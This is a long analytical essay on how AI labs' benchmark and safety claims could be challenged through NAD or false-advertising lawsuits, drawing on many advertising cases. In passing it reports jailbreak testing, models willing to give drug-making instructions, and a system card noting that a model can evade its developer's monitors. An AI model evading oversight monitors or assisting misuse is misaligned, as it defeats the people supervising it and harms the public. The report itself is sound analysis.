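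Anthropic found that o3 and the smaller o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, reports Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

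This exercise shows that competitors can find useful things with little more than a customer's access, but also that their tests can go wrong. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI used an AI grader, which scored Claude slightly below OpenAI's own reasoning models. When OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors, which were more common for the Claude models. For example, when a landlord asked how to hide a prejudice against families and disabled people, Opus 4 gave lawful advice on screening tenants, and the grader counted this as a failure. If OpenAI had filed a challenge based on the raw scores, it would have accused Anthropic of a weakness that was mostly due to grading errors.

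OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, partly because it had designed many of the tests to expose flaws in its own models. The results were also already dated, because the comparison covered models that OpenAI was replacing with GPT-5, launched earlier in August. Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test scenarios for other models, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. With a shared tool, a lab could more easily repeat a rival's test and find this kind of error.

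The two labs cooperated on this exercise, but a lab that expects a challenge might not want rivals testing its models, and its terms of service can give it a way to stop them. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, which prohibited customers from using the model to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. That exception was Anthropic's choice, and testing is hard to separate from product development, since a lab that studies a rival's strengths may well use what it learns. A challenge body could not rely on such exceptions and would need its members to promise access for testing.

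### Which claims could a challenge body decide?

The table shows what a challenge body could decide about each kind of claim. "Privileged access" means access to private tests, internal records or versions of a model that customers can't use.

| Kind of claim | Decidable now | Decidable only with privileged access | Not decidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative capability | Whether one public model beats another on an available test | Results on private tests | Which model is the "most intelligent" overall |
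| Absolute capability score | A public model's score on an available test | Scores on private tests or from unreleased models | Very little, if the lab kept its records |
| Safety test result | Resistance to known jailbreaks in a public model | Dangerous capabilities, behaviour without safeguards, performance of internal monitors | Whether a model will always behave safely |
| Kept commitments | Whether the lab published a promised document on time | Whether it paused unsafe work or applied internal safeguards | Whether it kept a promise too vague to break |
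| Predictions and opinions about risk | Whether the public facts behind them are correct | Whether internal measurements support them | Whether the risk really is "low" |

The last two columns are less of an obstacle than they seem, because the company making a claim has the burden of proof. A challenge body only has to decide whether OpenAI has evidence that Astra is the most intelligent model, not which model actually is. Unless the phrase counts as puffery, the body could find it unsupported because no accepted measure of intelligence exists.

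A lab that refused to let a neutral expert examine a private test would lose the challenge, so the body would need privileged access mainly to uphold claims. Without that access, it would reject true safety claims based on private tests along with false ones. Labs might then stop publishing safety results, which would leave the public knowing less than before.

Anthropic could defend its assessment that Opus 5.5 poses a low risk of catastrophe even if several of the facts behind it turned out to be wrong, by saying that the remaining facts still justified it. A lab could make such opinions testable by stating in advance which result would change its mind, such as the threshold score for biological weapons that Mowshowitz asked about.

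## What do false-advertising lawsuits add, and where do they stop?

A voluntary body can rule against a lab that keeps its tests secret, but it can't make the lab hand them over, as a federal court can. Under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and unfair competition, a company can sue a rival for false advertising. The court can order the rival to produce documents, stop making the claim and pay for the harm. But the company that sues has to prove its case, including that it has lost business, or is likely to, because of the claim.

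### What the plaintiff has to prove

The Act applies to a company that, in "commercial advertising or promotion", misrepresents the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of its own or someone else's goods, services or commercial activities. *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), from the law firm Troutman, lists the requirements courts have drawn from this wording.

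The plaintiff must identify a false or misleading statement of fact, so opinions and puffery don't count. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a dispute between two Black-owned bourbon companies in Kentucky over which came first. Brough Brothers also objected to its rival's use of the title "master distiller" for a former bank employee with an interest in bourbon. The court held that the title was a matter of opinion because distillers have no agreed standard for it, according to law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog post *CA6 interprets literal falsity narrowly but says materiality implements the standing requirement* (2026).

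OpenAI's phrase "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" could survive a lawsuit for the same reason. Intelligence has no accepted measure, so a rival could not prove the claim false in court, though the lack of a measure would hurt OpenAI at NAD.

The statement must also deceive, or tend to deceive, a substantial part of its audience. It must be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy, and it must enter interstate commerce, as almost anything on a public website does. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent, so a company can be liable for an honest mistake in a benchmark score.

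The last requirement is injury. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must have suffered harm to its sales or commercial reputation, and that the harm must flow directly from the deception, usually because deceived customers took their business elsewhere. Static Control made chips for companies that refurbished used Lexmark toner cartridges, and it complained that Lexmark had told those companies it was illegal to use the chips. The Court let Static Control sue even though it didn't compete directly with Lexmark. Consumers can't sue under the Act, because overpaying for a product is not that kind of harm.

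Anthropic could therefore sue over OpenAI's claim that Astra causes far fewer unintended outcomes than Claude Fable 5.1, but a research institute worried about catastrophic risk generally could not.

Courts disagree about how much harm a competitor must allege at the start of a lawsuit. In January 2026 a California court let ChowNow, which sells software to restaurants, pursue part of its case against a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChowNow’s False Advertising Claims Against Rival Move Forward* (2026). Two months later an Ohio court found that an animal feed company had not alleged enough harm to sue Purina, although the two competed directly and customers had asked about Purina's claims.

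### Literally false, or true but misleading

If a claim is literally false, the court presumes that it deceived people, at least when the plaintiff is asking for an order to stop the claim. OpenAI's claim that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would be literally false if its own records showed 90%.

An accurate claim can also mislead. The numbers in Anthropic's table may all be correct, but it gives Fable's score at extra-high effort and Gemini's at medium effort. Google would have to show that readers thought the models were compared under equal conditions, and courts usually expect a consumer survey to prove that.

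In a typical survey, an expert shows the advertisement to a few hundred likely buyers and asks what message they took from it. A control group sees a version without the disputed element. If 45% of the first group and 20% of the control group take away the false message, the expert attributes the 25-point difference to the advertisement. Courts have often accepted a difference of about 20 points as substantial. A survey about an AI model might have to recruit managers who buy software for large companies, who are harder to find than toothpaste buyers. NAD would decide by reading the table itself, without a survey.

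The Sixth Circuit drew the line between false and misleading claims in the advertiser's favour. Brough Brothers had no survey and argued only that its rival Fresh Bourbon's claim to be "first" was literally false. Fresh Bourbon had distilled bourbon in 2018 at another company's distillery, while Brough Brothers opened its own distillery in 2020, before Fresh Bourbon had one. The claim was true on one reasonable reading and false on another, so Brough Brothers lost. A lab that claims to lead "in coding" could escape liability in the same way if it leads on one respectable benchmark.

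### When tests don't prove what the advertiser says

The plaintiff's burden is lighter if the advertiser claims that tests prove something. The plaintiff can then win by showing that the tests were unreliable or don't support the claim, without having to show that the product is bad. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this rule to grass seed advertisements in *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997).

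The rule would suit many disputes over AI evaluations. Anthropic could defeat OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Fable 5.1 by obtaining the test through the court and showing, for example, that OpenAI had used a harness that handicapped Fable. It would not need to prove that Fable causes as few accidents as Astra.

In March 2026, a New York court read the rule narrowly. McKeon, which makes fire shutters for buildings, had sued a competitor that advertised its shutters as certified to a safety standard, arguing that the test reports didn't justify the certificate. The court ruled against McKeon because the competitor had claimed only that a third party had certified its shutters, which was true. The court also thought the rule applied only when a company claims to be better than others. Tushnet thinks that part is wrong, and it is hard to see why "tests prove it cures headaches" should be safer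 from a lawsuit than "tests prove it cures headaches faster".

The part of the ruling about certification could matter more for AI. If an industry body such as SAFA certified models, a lab could truthfully advertise its certificate, and a rival might have no case even with good evidence that the body had tested the model badly.

### Inflated projectors

The closest parallel to an inflated benchmark score is Epson's lawsuit accusing Global Aiptek of exaggerating the brightness of projectors it sells under the HP brand. Brightness is measured in lumens, using an international standard, and shops list it near the top of their comparison tables.

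Global Aiptek had advertised one projector model at various brightnesses, including 4,500 and 2,000 lumens. Epson's tests found an average of 1,655 lumens and never more than 1,732. In December 2025 a California court held the brightness claims literally false, as Tushnet reports in *naked licensing could constitute false advertising of origin* (2026). Global Aiptek didn't test its projectors, and one of its principals instead looked at them and relied on "personal perception" and "instinct". The company had reports from a testing firm in China but produced no expert to vouch for them, so Epson's results were unrebutted.

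Global Aiptek also argued that some of its figures described light inside the projector, before it leaves the lens. The court found no reason to think buyers would understand that, and the company could not define the "laser lumens" it advertised.

The two companies then settled. Epson (2026) announced that Global Aiptek had agreed to correct its figures worldwide and use the international standard. One model's rating fell from 200 lumens to 100, and another's from 250 to 130.

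A rival could bring much the same case over a public model's score on a public benchmark by buying access, running the test and comparing the results. But AI benchmarks have no equivalent of the brightness standard to fix the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts. The lab would bring its own experts, and each side would defend a plausible way of running the test.

Epson has brought such cases for years. In 2017 a court ordered another seller to list its projector's brightness as either "undetermined" or 80 lumens, the figure Epson had measured. In 2025 Epson won against Comaogo, which had advertised 9,500 lumens for projectors that produced 110, according to Home Technology Review (2025). It won by default because Comaogo didn't defend itself. The court banned Comaogo from selling projectors online or in shops and ordered it to pay more than $390,000, Epson (2025) reported.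 Each lawsuit dealt with one seller, and new sellers kept exaggerating their projectors' brightness.

### What a court can order, and how long it takes

Each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath. The judge can restrict the most sensitive material to the opposing side's outside lawyers and independent experts. A rival's experts could therefore examine a lab's private test, whereas a challenger at NAD gets only a summary.

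A company that wins a false-advertising lawsuit can recover its own losses, the cost of corrective advertising and the profits its rival made from the false claim. If the rival doesn't properly obey an order, the winner can go back to the judge. In November 2025, for example, a California court ruled on where a kitchen appliance company had to put its disclaimers.

Damages are difficult to win, though, because a plaintiff must prove that the claim actually deceived customers, even if it was literally false, according to Tushnet's *damages requirement trips up another false advertising case with sophisticated customers*. That rule helped defeat Agilent's suit against Axion, which also makes instruments for studying cells. In *CareDx v. Natera*, a jury awarded CareDx about $45 million over Natera's claims that its test for transplant patients was more accurate than CareDx's. The trial judge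 cancelled the award for lack of such proof, and an appeals court agreed in 2025.

Some plaintiffs recover money without a clear-cut falsehood. Fiskars, which makes cutting tools, was ordered to give up $1.4 million in profits over its claims about cutting power, and it failed to get that amount reduced. The claims weren't literally false, and only a minority of people surveyed thought they mattered (Tushnet's *Fiskars can’t cut down $1.4 million disgorgement award* (2025)).

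| Case | Filed | Decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon v. T-Mobile (savings on phone plans) | 2026 | March 2026 | Preliminary injunction against T-Mobile |
| Bayer v. Johnson & Johnson (cancer drugs) | 2026 | April 2026 | Preliminary injunction denied |
| Epson v. Global Aiptek (projectors) | 2023 | December 2025 | Brightness claims literally false |
| Agilent v. Axion (laboratory instruments) | 2023 | March 2026 | Axion won without a trial |
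| Vericool v. Igloo (coolers) | 2022 | May 2026 | Igloo won on appeal |
| CareDx v. Natera (medical tests) | 2019 | August 2025 | Claims false, but no damages |

These cases are not a representative sample, but they show that a preliminary injunction, which stops a claim until the trial, can arrive as quickly as an NAD decision, while a final judgment takes years. Verizon sued T-Mobile in 2026 over the promise that customers who switched would "Save Over $1,000", and less than 13 weeks later, on March 30, the court blocked the claim as likely false, as described in Tushnet's *Court enjoins T-Mobile’s “Save over $1000” campaign for comparing apples to oranges*. To get an injunction, the plaintiff has to act fast, because courts take delay as a sign that the harm isn't urgent. By the time of a final judgment, an AI lab would have replaced the model several times.

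A lawsuit also costs far more than an NAD challenge. Experts, surveys and document searches can easily bring the bill to millions of dollars, and the winner usually pays its own lawyers. The leading labs could afford this, but they might worry more about having to open their files to a competitor, which can countersue.

Drug makers have had more success at NAD than in court. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk won changes at NAD in nearly all their cases about compounded weight-loss drugs. In three lawsuits by drug makers against sellers of these drugs, judges dismissed most of the claims and interpreted *Lexmark* differently. Novo has since sued Lilly, alleging that Lilly's ads use outdated data to suggest that Lilly's drugs work better than Novo's (EMARKETER's *Novo Nordisk sues Eli Lilly over ‘misleading’ drug ads*). A lab that compared its new model with a rival's old scores would be open to the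 same complaint.

### Scientific conclusions

Courts are reluctant to settle scientific disagreements. *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013) concerned two competing drugs that help premature babies breathe. The maker of one drug paid for a study, published in a peer-reviewed journal, which found a lower death rate among babies given that drug. ONY, which made the other, argued that the study left out data that might explain the difference. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim. Under the ruling, a company may publish its conclusion on a question scientists genuinely disagree about, as long as the data are not fraudulent and it describes the data and methods accurately.

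Similar reasoning helped Johnson & Johnson in April 2026. It had announced a study in which patients on its prostate cancer drug had a 51% lower risk of death than patients on Bayer's. About 92% of the first group and 86% of the second survived. Bayer argued that doctors had given its drug to sicker patients, but its experts had no data showing this, and Bayer had used the same methods in its own research, according to Tushnet's *Bayer can’t enjoin J&J’s cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes* (2026).

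Johnson & Johnson's statement that its drug "reduces" the risk of death was more doubtful, because a study of existing patient records can't normally prove cause and effect. The judge accepted that doctors would understand this, since the press release mentioned at least 14 times that the study used real-world data. NAD had objected to much the same weakness in SafelyYou's claim that its software was "proven to reduce falls". The two claims had different audiences, but the comparison still shows how much the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

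It is unclear how far *ONY* applies beyond academic articles. Some courts have refused to give companies broad immunity elsewhere and have allowed suits over severely flawed studies. The judge in Bayer's case didn't have to decide this, because Bayer would have lost either way, but doubted that the protection could be limited to academic publications.

If the protection applies to AI labs, it favors those that explain their tests. A system card that describes the scenarios, the number of runs and the known weaknesses would be hard to challenge, even if its conclusion was debatable. A claim such as "GPT-6 Astra did this in 0% of cases" would be easier to challenge if it appeared alone on a launch page. A judgment that catastrophic risk is "low" would be almost impossible to challenge, because researchers disagree about it and the lab can show its reasoning.

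### Being first, and keeping promises

Some false statements fall outside the Act. Igloo advertised "the world's first eco sensitive cooler, made from 100% biodegradable materials", although a smaller company, Vericool, had already been selling one. In the Ninth Circuit's *Vericool World, LLC v. Igloo Products Corp* (2026), two of the three judges held that Vericool could not sue even if Igloo's claim was false. They read the Act as covering product features that a buyer can observe. Nobody can tell by using or testing a cooler whether it was the first on the market, and credit for new ideas belongs to patent law.

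The third judge, Patrick Bumatay, argued that a product's "nature" and "characteristics" include things a buyer can't observe. Two months earlier, in the bourbon case, the Sixth Circuit had also treated a claim to be first as something a court could find false.

The Ninth Circuit's view matters more for AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California. A lab that falsely claimed to have built the first model with some ability would probably be safe from rivals' false-advertising suits there. Rivals could still challenge a false benchmark score, since anyone with access can test the model. A rival might also win if buyers took "first" to mean that the rival's model lacked the ability. Vericool raised a similar argument too late.

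It is less clear that a rival could sue over a lab's claim to have kept its commitments. The judges in Vericool's case relied on an earlier dispute over karaoke recordings, in which one company accused another of falsely telling customers that it had licensed its songs. The court had rejected the accusation because a licence is not a characteristic of the recording. OpenAI's statement that it paused workloads that lacked the required safeguards is similar, because it describes what the company did and a customer can't detect that in the model. A rival could reply that the Act also covers "commercial activities", but the trend of the cases is against that argument.

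### Is a system card an advertisement?

A system card may not count as advertising, though a launch page plainly does. To decide, courts generally ask whether the document is commercial speech, whether the company published it to influence customers, and whether it reached enough of them.

The most useful recent case is about online advertising. DoubleVerify helps companies avoid paying for ads that only bots see. A competitor, Adalytics, published a technical report suggesting that DoubleVerify's customers were paying for such ads anyway. DoubleVerify sued, and in April 2026 a Maryland judge let most of the case continue, as Tushnet reports in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims* (2026).

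The judge thought the report read more like an analysis than a sales pitch. But Adalytics had stated on its website that it released such work partly to attract clients. It had also published the report on that site rather than in a peer-reviewed journal, which weakened its defence that the report was scientific opinion. Adalytics had warned readers not to assume that any company was at fault, but this didn't protect it, because the warning didn't address the specific message that customers were being billed.

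Much of this applies to system cards, which labs publish on their own websites, without peer review, on the day they start selling the model. Giving a model away wouldn't necessarily protect a lab. In March 2026 a Massachusetts judge let a false-advertising suit proceed against a nonprofit that offered free pregnancy services, partly because the nonprofit used those services to raise money.

Labs have good arguments that a system card is not advertising. The judge emphasised that Adalytics' report attacked a competitor's product, whereas most of a system card describes the lab's own model, including faults that no advertiser would volunteer, such as Astra's ability to evade OpenAI's monitors. Its readers include researchers and regulators, and California law requires large developers to publish some of the same information. The Maryland ruling was also preliminary. The judge decided only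 that the report could count as advertising if DoubleVerify's allegations were true.

The answer may well vary within a single card. A chart that ranks the model above a named competitor looks like promotion, while a list of the model's failures does not. A paper in a scientific journal would be safest from a false-advertising claim because of *ONY*, and a paper on the lab's own website would be closer to Adalytics' report.

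A challenger can often avoid the problem by suing over the launch page and using the card as evidence. That doesn't work for claims that appear only in a card or a risk report, which is where labs make most of their claims about catastrophic risk.

### Do buyers care about safety claims?

Global Aiptek never disputed that brightness matters to people who buy projectors, but an AI lab would dispute whether a safety claim matters to its customers.

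It would probably lose for some claims. OpenAI put its comparison with Claude Fable 5.1 on a page for business customers, presumably because it expected them to care. A company about to give an AI agent access to confidential files would obviously care how often the agent leaks or deletes them.

Anthropic's assessment that Opus 5.5 carries a low risk of catastrophic harm probably attracts few customers. A rival could argue that such statements build a reputation for safety, and that this reputation wins contracts with banks and governments. The rival would still have to connect this particular assessment to those contracts.

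Appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must prove materiality separately when a claim is literally false. The Sixth Circuit left the question open, but it pointed out that a claim can't damage a competitor if it doesn't affect what people buy. So rivals largely can't go to court over the claims they have little reason to contest at NAD.

### Have AI companies sued each other?

As of December 2026, no leading AI lab appears to have sued another under the Lanham Act over a claim about a model's performance or safety, though labs do go to court over other matters. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI and Apple in August 2025, accusing them of conspiring to monopolise the smartphone and chatbot markets (Rowe, 2025, *Musk’s xAI Sues OpenAI and Apple for Being Anticompetitive*). Encyclopaedia Britannica has used the Lanham Act against OpenAI, but its complaint is that ChatGPT shows false information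 alongside Britannica's name (Reed Smith, *Citation frustration part II*).

The closest case involves two companies that sell AI assistants to doctors. OpenEvidence sued Doximity in the summer of 2025, alleging that Doximity had used impostor doctors to steal trade secrets. Doximity sued back, accusing OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims (Van Alstin, *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other in spat over medical AI*). They settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*), so no trial will establish whether OpenEvidence's claims were false.

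While the lawsuits were under way, the two companies also disagreed about a benchmark. In July 2026, researchers from Stanford and Harvard published NOHARM, which tested AI models on 1,100 real medical cases, and Doximity's assistant came top. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected that the study had not been peer-reviewed and that a rigorous study would not allow "re-tests" for AIs "with perfect memories" (Lazarus, 2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*). Nine days earlier, OpenEvidence (2026) had promoted another finding in a press release, apparently from the same study, that physicians preferred its product to every other chatbot combined.

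Nadler's objection to the repeated test was serious, and a neutral body could have investigated it. A lawsuit would have been a poor way to raise it because the score came from outside researchers. Doximity could have defended itself, much as the maker of the certified fire shutters did, by pointing out that it had accurately reported someone else's result.

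## Do companies obey NAD, and what happens when they refuse?

Unlike a court, NAD can only make recommendations, so its decisions help buyers only if companies follow them. By NAD's account, nearly all do. In 2016 it put the rate at more than 90%, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *‘Impactful meaningful self-regulation’* (2016). Natural Products Insider's *How National Advertising Division has increased trust in dietary supplement advertising* gives a later figure of around 95%, which covers NAD, NARB and a sister programme for direct selling companies. The highest figure, a "reported" 97%, comes from the law firm Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General and Social Media*.

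### What the compliance rate counts

NAD does not seem to have published how it calculates its compliance rate. It could be counting advertisers that promise to comply, advertisements that change, or cases in which nobody complains again. In August 2025, for example, T-Mobile promised to comply with a NARB decision about its savings claims. Five months later, NARB concluded that T-Mobile had not made a genuine attempt to do so. T-Mobile would count as compliant only under the first definition.

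In 2025, NAD referred the advertiser to the government in 12 of its 143 closed cases, so 92% of cases ended without a referral. In 86 cases that year, the advertiser changed its claims or NAD recommended that it do so. NAD referred four advertisers after compliance proceedings, and four failures for 86 cases would mean a compliance rate of about 95%. Both percentages are rough, and both count T-Mobile's savings claims as a success because nobody referred T-Mobile over them in 2025.

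Lawyers who analysed NAD's record for a 2019 conference of the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) got a similar result, counting 65 referrals in 664 decisions from 2010 to 2016, or about one in ten (ANA, *Trust the Process?*, 2019). The other nine in ten is close to the compliance rate NAD was giving in 2016, so NAD may simply have been reporting the share of cases it didn't refer. No independent study appears to have checked whether the advertisements changed.

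### Who checks

NAD usually learns that a company has disobeyed when the challenger complains again. It then opens a compliance proceeding and asks the advertiser what it has done to comply. The best description of this process is in the American Bar Association Section of Antitrust Law's *Self-Regulation of Advertising in the United States*, a 2015 review by 59 lawyers, companies and trade associations, most of them users of NAD. At that time, an advertiser had a "reasonable" period to change its advertising, with no fixed deadline, and five business days to answer once NAD asked. According to the review, NAD couldn't afford the tracking reports that show whether a commercial is still on the air.

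NAD closed 24 compliance proceedings in 2025, more than one for every four cases that ended in changes that year. Some of the proceedings followed up older decisions, and a proceeding shows only that someone suspected a problem, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of advertisers disobeyed. BBB National Programs lists four of the proceedings as ending in referral and labels the other 20 only as compliance cases, which doesn't show whether the advertiser had obeyed. NARB used the same label for its October 2025 review of T-Mobile, in which it recommended that T-Mobile change its advertising again.

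Rivals do nearly all of this checking. Of the 24 proceedings, 23 came from competitor cases and one from NAD's own monitoring, although NAD closed 33 monitoring cases in 2025. The more likely explanation is that no one checked whether companies complied after monitoring cases, though companies may behave better after NAD itself has investigated them. A challenge body for AI labs would have the same weakness. If it opened its own case on a claim about catastrophic risk because no rival would, it would also have to check for itself whether the lab had corrected the claim.

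An advertiser can also delay without disobeying, because it may keep running an advertisement while it appeals. Most members of the ABA group were concerned that some companies appealed for this reason. They couldn't agree on a remedy, partly because a stricter rule might drive advertisers away from NAD. The tactic can't be very common now, since companies filed only seven appeals in 2025.

### Why most companies comply

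Publicity is one reason companies comply. At first, NAD kept its cases private and named only advertisers that defied NARB. In 1972 the Washington editor of *Advertising Age* complained that this secrecy "shields incompetence and non-performance", and the system soon began publishing its decisions. Today it also issues a separate press release about any company that refuses to take part.

But publicity can also hurt a company that obeys. Lawyers who bring consumer class actions read NAD's decisions for ideas, and the ABA group heard that some decisions showed them how to build a case. Large companies were particularly worried about this, though none said it would stop using NAD. An AI lab that lost a challenge over a safety claim would probably worry more, because its customers and regulators would read the decision too.

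Companies that expect to use NAD again have another reason to comply, because a company that ignores one decision can hardly expect its rivals to respect the next. The ANA lawyers found only one case before 2017 in which an advertiser with more than one earlier NAD case refused to take part. The advertiser was Walmart, which refused in 2015 over an advertisement about raising its starting wage, not about a product. Four more companies with earlier cases refused in 2017 and 2018, including Verizon, which had been through 24. Verizon and T-Mobile, another of the four, had some reason to doubt that the FTC had power over phone companies. Both later returned to NAD.

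The ANA lawyers thought the threat of referral mattered most. An FTC investigation can be long and expensive, and can end in an order that restricts a company's advertising for years. This threat is hard to separate from the other two reasons, because the companies with the most to lose from an investigation are often well-known brands that use NAD regularly.

### What the FTC does with referrals

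At a 2016 NAD conference, Mary Engle, who then led advertising practices at the FTC, described the results of 50 referrals, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission’s Handling of Referrals*. The ABA group had published a similar breakdown of 57 earlier referrals. The two periods overlap, so the columns can't be added together.

| What happened | Referrals from 2009 to 2014 | Referrals from January 2011 to August 2016 |
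|---|---|---|
| Advertiser returned to NAD | 14 | 11 (22%) |
| No FTC action, or outcome unclear | 7 | 11 (22%) |
| FTC staff resolved it without an investigation | 10 | 10 (20%) |
| Still under FTC review | Not listed | 7 (14%) |
| Formal investigation, later closed | 12 | 4 (8%) |
| Related to an existing FTC investigation or lawsuit | 5 | 4 (8%) |
| No FTC action because of someone else's lawsuit | 2 | 1 (2%) |
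| FTC enforcement action | 1 | 1 (2%) |
| Total, including a few cases with no listed outcome | 57 | 50 |

The one enforcement action among Engle's 50 referrals was presumably against COORGA Nutraceuticals, which sold a supplement that it said eliminated gray hair. NAD referred the company to the FTC in December 2013. The FTC sued in May 2015 and announced injunctions and a payment of $391,335 in September 2016, almost three years after the referral.

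Milder pressure produced most of the effect. Engle explained that the FTC starts by encouraging the advertiser to go back to NAD, and 11 of the 50 did. FTC staff settled another 10 matters informally. A call from a government lawyer may be enough to persuade a company that has simply ignored NAD's letters.

Formal investigations seem to have become rarer well before 2017. The ABA group counted 12 formal investigations that the FTC later closed, while Engle counted four. Both counts include referrals from 2011 to 2014, so if the FTC sorted the cases the same way both times, at least eight of the 12 came from referrals in 2009 and 2010.

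Alexander Goldman, a staff attorney at NAD, published newer figures in BBB National Programs' *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019). In 19 closed referrals from 2015 and 2016, nine advertisers returned to NAD and five changed or dropped their claims. In 19 from 2017 and 2018, four returned and nine changed or dropped their claims. The FTC took no action on four referrals in each period.

Goldman concluded that the FTC had resolved 15 of 19 referrals in each period and that ignoring NAD was a bad gamble. NAD benefits if advertisers believe this, and the count is generous. It includes three cases across the two periods that the FTC investigated and closed without any change to the advertising, and it leaves out open cases and those in which the FTC decided it had no jurisdiction. Even without the three investigations, 14 advertisers in the first period and 13 in the second either went back to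 NAD or changed their claims.

The ANA lawyers counted 15 referrals in 2017 and 16 in 2018, up from an average of fewer than ten a year. They also noticed that the FTC was replying faster, answering at least eight referrals within 40 days, more than in the previous seven years combined.

A fast response from the FTC sometimes helped the challenger. Conair agreed to stop calling its Cuisinart brand "The Most Trusted Name in the Kitchen", and the FTC closed the matter two months after the referral. But the FTC took only three days to decline to act against the maker of Perfect Prime, an anti-aging serum, citing its resources and priorities among other reasons. It took 15 days to decline to review a referral of T-Mobile, saying the Federal Communications Commission was better placed to handle it.

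No comparable count seems to exist for referrals after 2018, so the evidence on the current FTC is mostly people's statements. At NAD's September 2025 conference, Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, promised "business as usual" on NAD's referrals, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Snapshots from the NAD Conference*. FTC commissioner Mark Meador also praised NAD warmly there. By May 2026, Jennifer Adams, a lawyer who advises supplement companies, described "a noted lack of action on NAD referrals" in NutraIngredients' *National Advertising Division refers Iron Rock NAD+ claims to regulators*, and said companies now consider this when deciding whether to participate.

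That is one lawyer's impression, but it comes from someone whose clients make this decision, and a promise of business as usual is compatible with doing very little. Even so, companies have not abandoned NAD. Referrals made up about 8% of closed cases in 2025, no more than in the years when the FTC was busier. If Adams is right, publicity and the wish to keep using the forum may produce more of the compliance than NAD's supporters think. Companies may also be slow to notice that a threat has weakened.

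### State attorneys general and social media platforms

NAD has begun to send cases elsewhere. In one case Olshan describes, a reproductive rights organisation challenged Problem Pregnancy, a Massachusetts centre that advertised "Abortion Near Me" but offered neither abortions nor referrals for them. The centre never answered NAD's letters, so NAD referred it to the Massachusetts attorney general and reported the advertising to social media platforms.

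NAD did much the same with Iron Rock, whose supplement label displayed "8,457MG" in large print. Buyers could read this as the amount of NAD+, a compound sold as an anti-aging supplement, but each capsule contained 150 milligrams of it. Iron Rock did not say whether it would comply, so NAD announced it would refer the company to regulators, including state attorneys general, and to the platforms that ran its ads.

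Platforms could turn out to be more useful than attorneys general. An attorney general has to investigate and perhaps sue, but a company such as Meta can remove an advertisement under its own policies. Olshan expects prompt removals but doesn't name an advertisement that a platform has taken down. Adams thinks it will be some time before anyone can judge the new approach.

This threat would matter much less to an AI lab than to a supplement seller that finds its customers on Facebook. Labs publish their most important claims on their own websites, where no outside platform can remove them. Google also runs some of the largest advertising platforms, so it would sometimes have to decide whether to remove a competitor's ad.

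### AT&T advertises its rival's losses

The hardest test of NAD's authority in recent years came from AT&T and T-Mobile, two of its most frequent users. On October 23, 2025, AT&T launched a television commercial in which the actor Luke Wilson held up a mock tabloid with the headline "T-Mobile Most Challenged for Deceptive Ads". AT&T said in an accompanying press release that NAD had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years.

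NAD forbids companies to use its decisions for promotion. The day after AT&T did so in an advertising campaign, NAD told it to pull the material by that evening and publicly announced that AT&T had broken the rules (BBB National Programs, 2025). AT&T says several television networks stopped showing the campaign's commercial.

On October 30, AT&T sued BBB National Programs in a federal court in Dallas. AT&T's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argued that the commercial never mentioned NAD, that NAD had published all the decisions itself, and that the First Amendment protected accurate statements about them. It also argued that NAD's procedures did not bind AT&T because the company had never signed a contract to follow them.

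AT&T's complaint was about much more than the commercial. AT&T called NAD's process "broken" and accused T-Mobile of asking for extensions and delaying corrections so that misleading advertisements could run for months. It also accused NAD of allowing this and of repeatedly failing to refer T-Mobile to the FTC.

AT&T's list of 16 decisions is accurate, but it makes T-Mobile look somewhat worse than it should. Twice, two rivals had separately challenged the same claim, so the list covers 14 disputes. The commercial's headline was even weaker because it counted challenges, not losses. AT&T could make T-Mobile "most challenged" by filing more complaints, and T-Mobile said AT&T had filed most of them. AT&T had also been through a compliance review of its own that year, apparently over its satellite calling advertisements.

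The list still shows a company making similar claims again after losing.

| Subject of T-Mobile's claim | Decisions against it |
|---|---|
| "Most reliable" 5G network, according to the testing company umlaut | February 2022, March 2023 |
| "Price Lock" | November 2022 (phone plans), June 2024 (home internet) |
| Savings of 20% | November 2022, November 2024, January 2025, May 2025 |

T-Mobile responded to the lawsuit by telling NAD that it strongly supported self-regulation but would not take part in AT&T's challenge over its 5G capacity while the suit was pending. On December 10, BBB National Programs announced that it would refer the case to state attorneys general and the platforms where the claims had appeared, as well as the FTC.

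T-Mobile also said it had serious concerns about confidentiality. The concerns had some basis, because AT&T was asking the court to declare NAD's procedures unenforceable, and those procedures limit what a challenger may do with a case. But T-Mobile could have used NAD's confidentiality rules to keep much of its evidence from AT&T.

Later that month, NAD wrote to AT&T that the commercial did not break its rules after all and that networks were free to show it. AT&T dropped the suit the following day, according to MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*. A T-Mobile spokesperson called the retraction "bad news for industry self-regulation".

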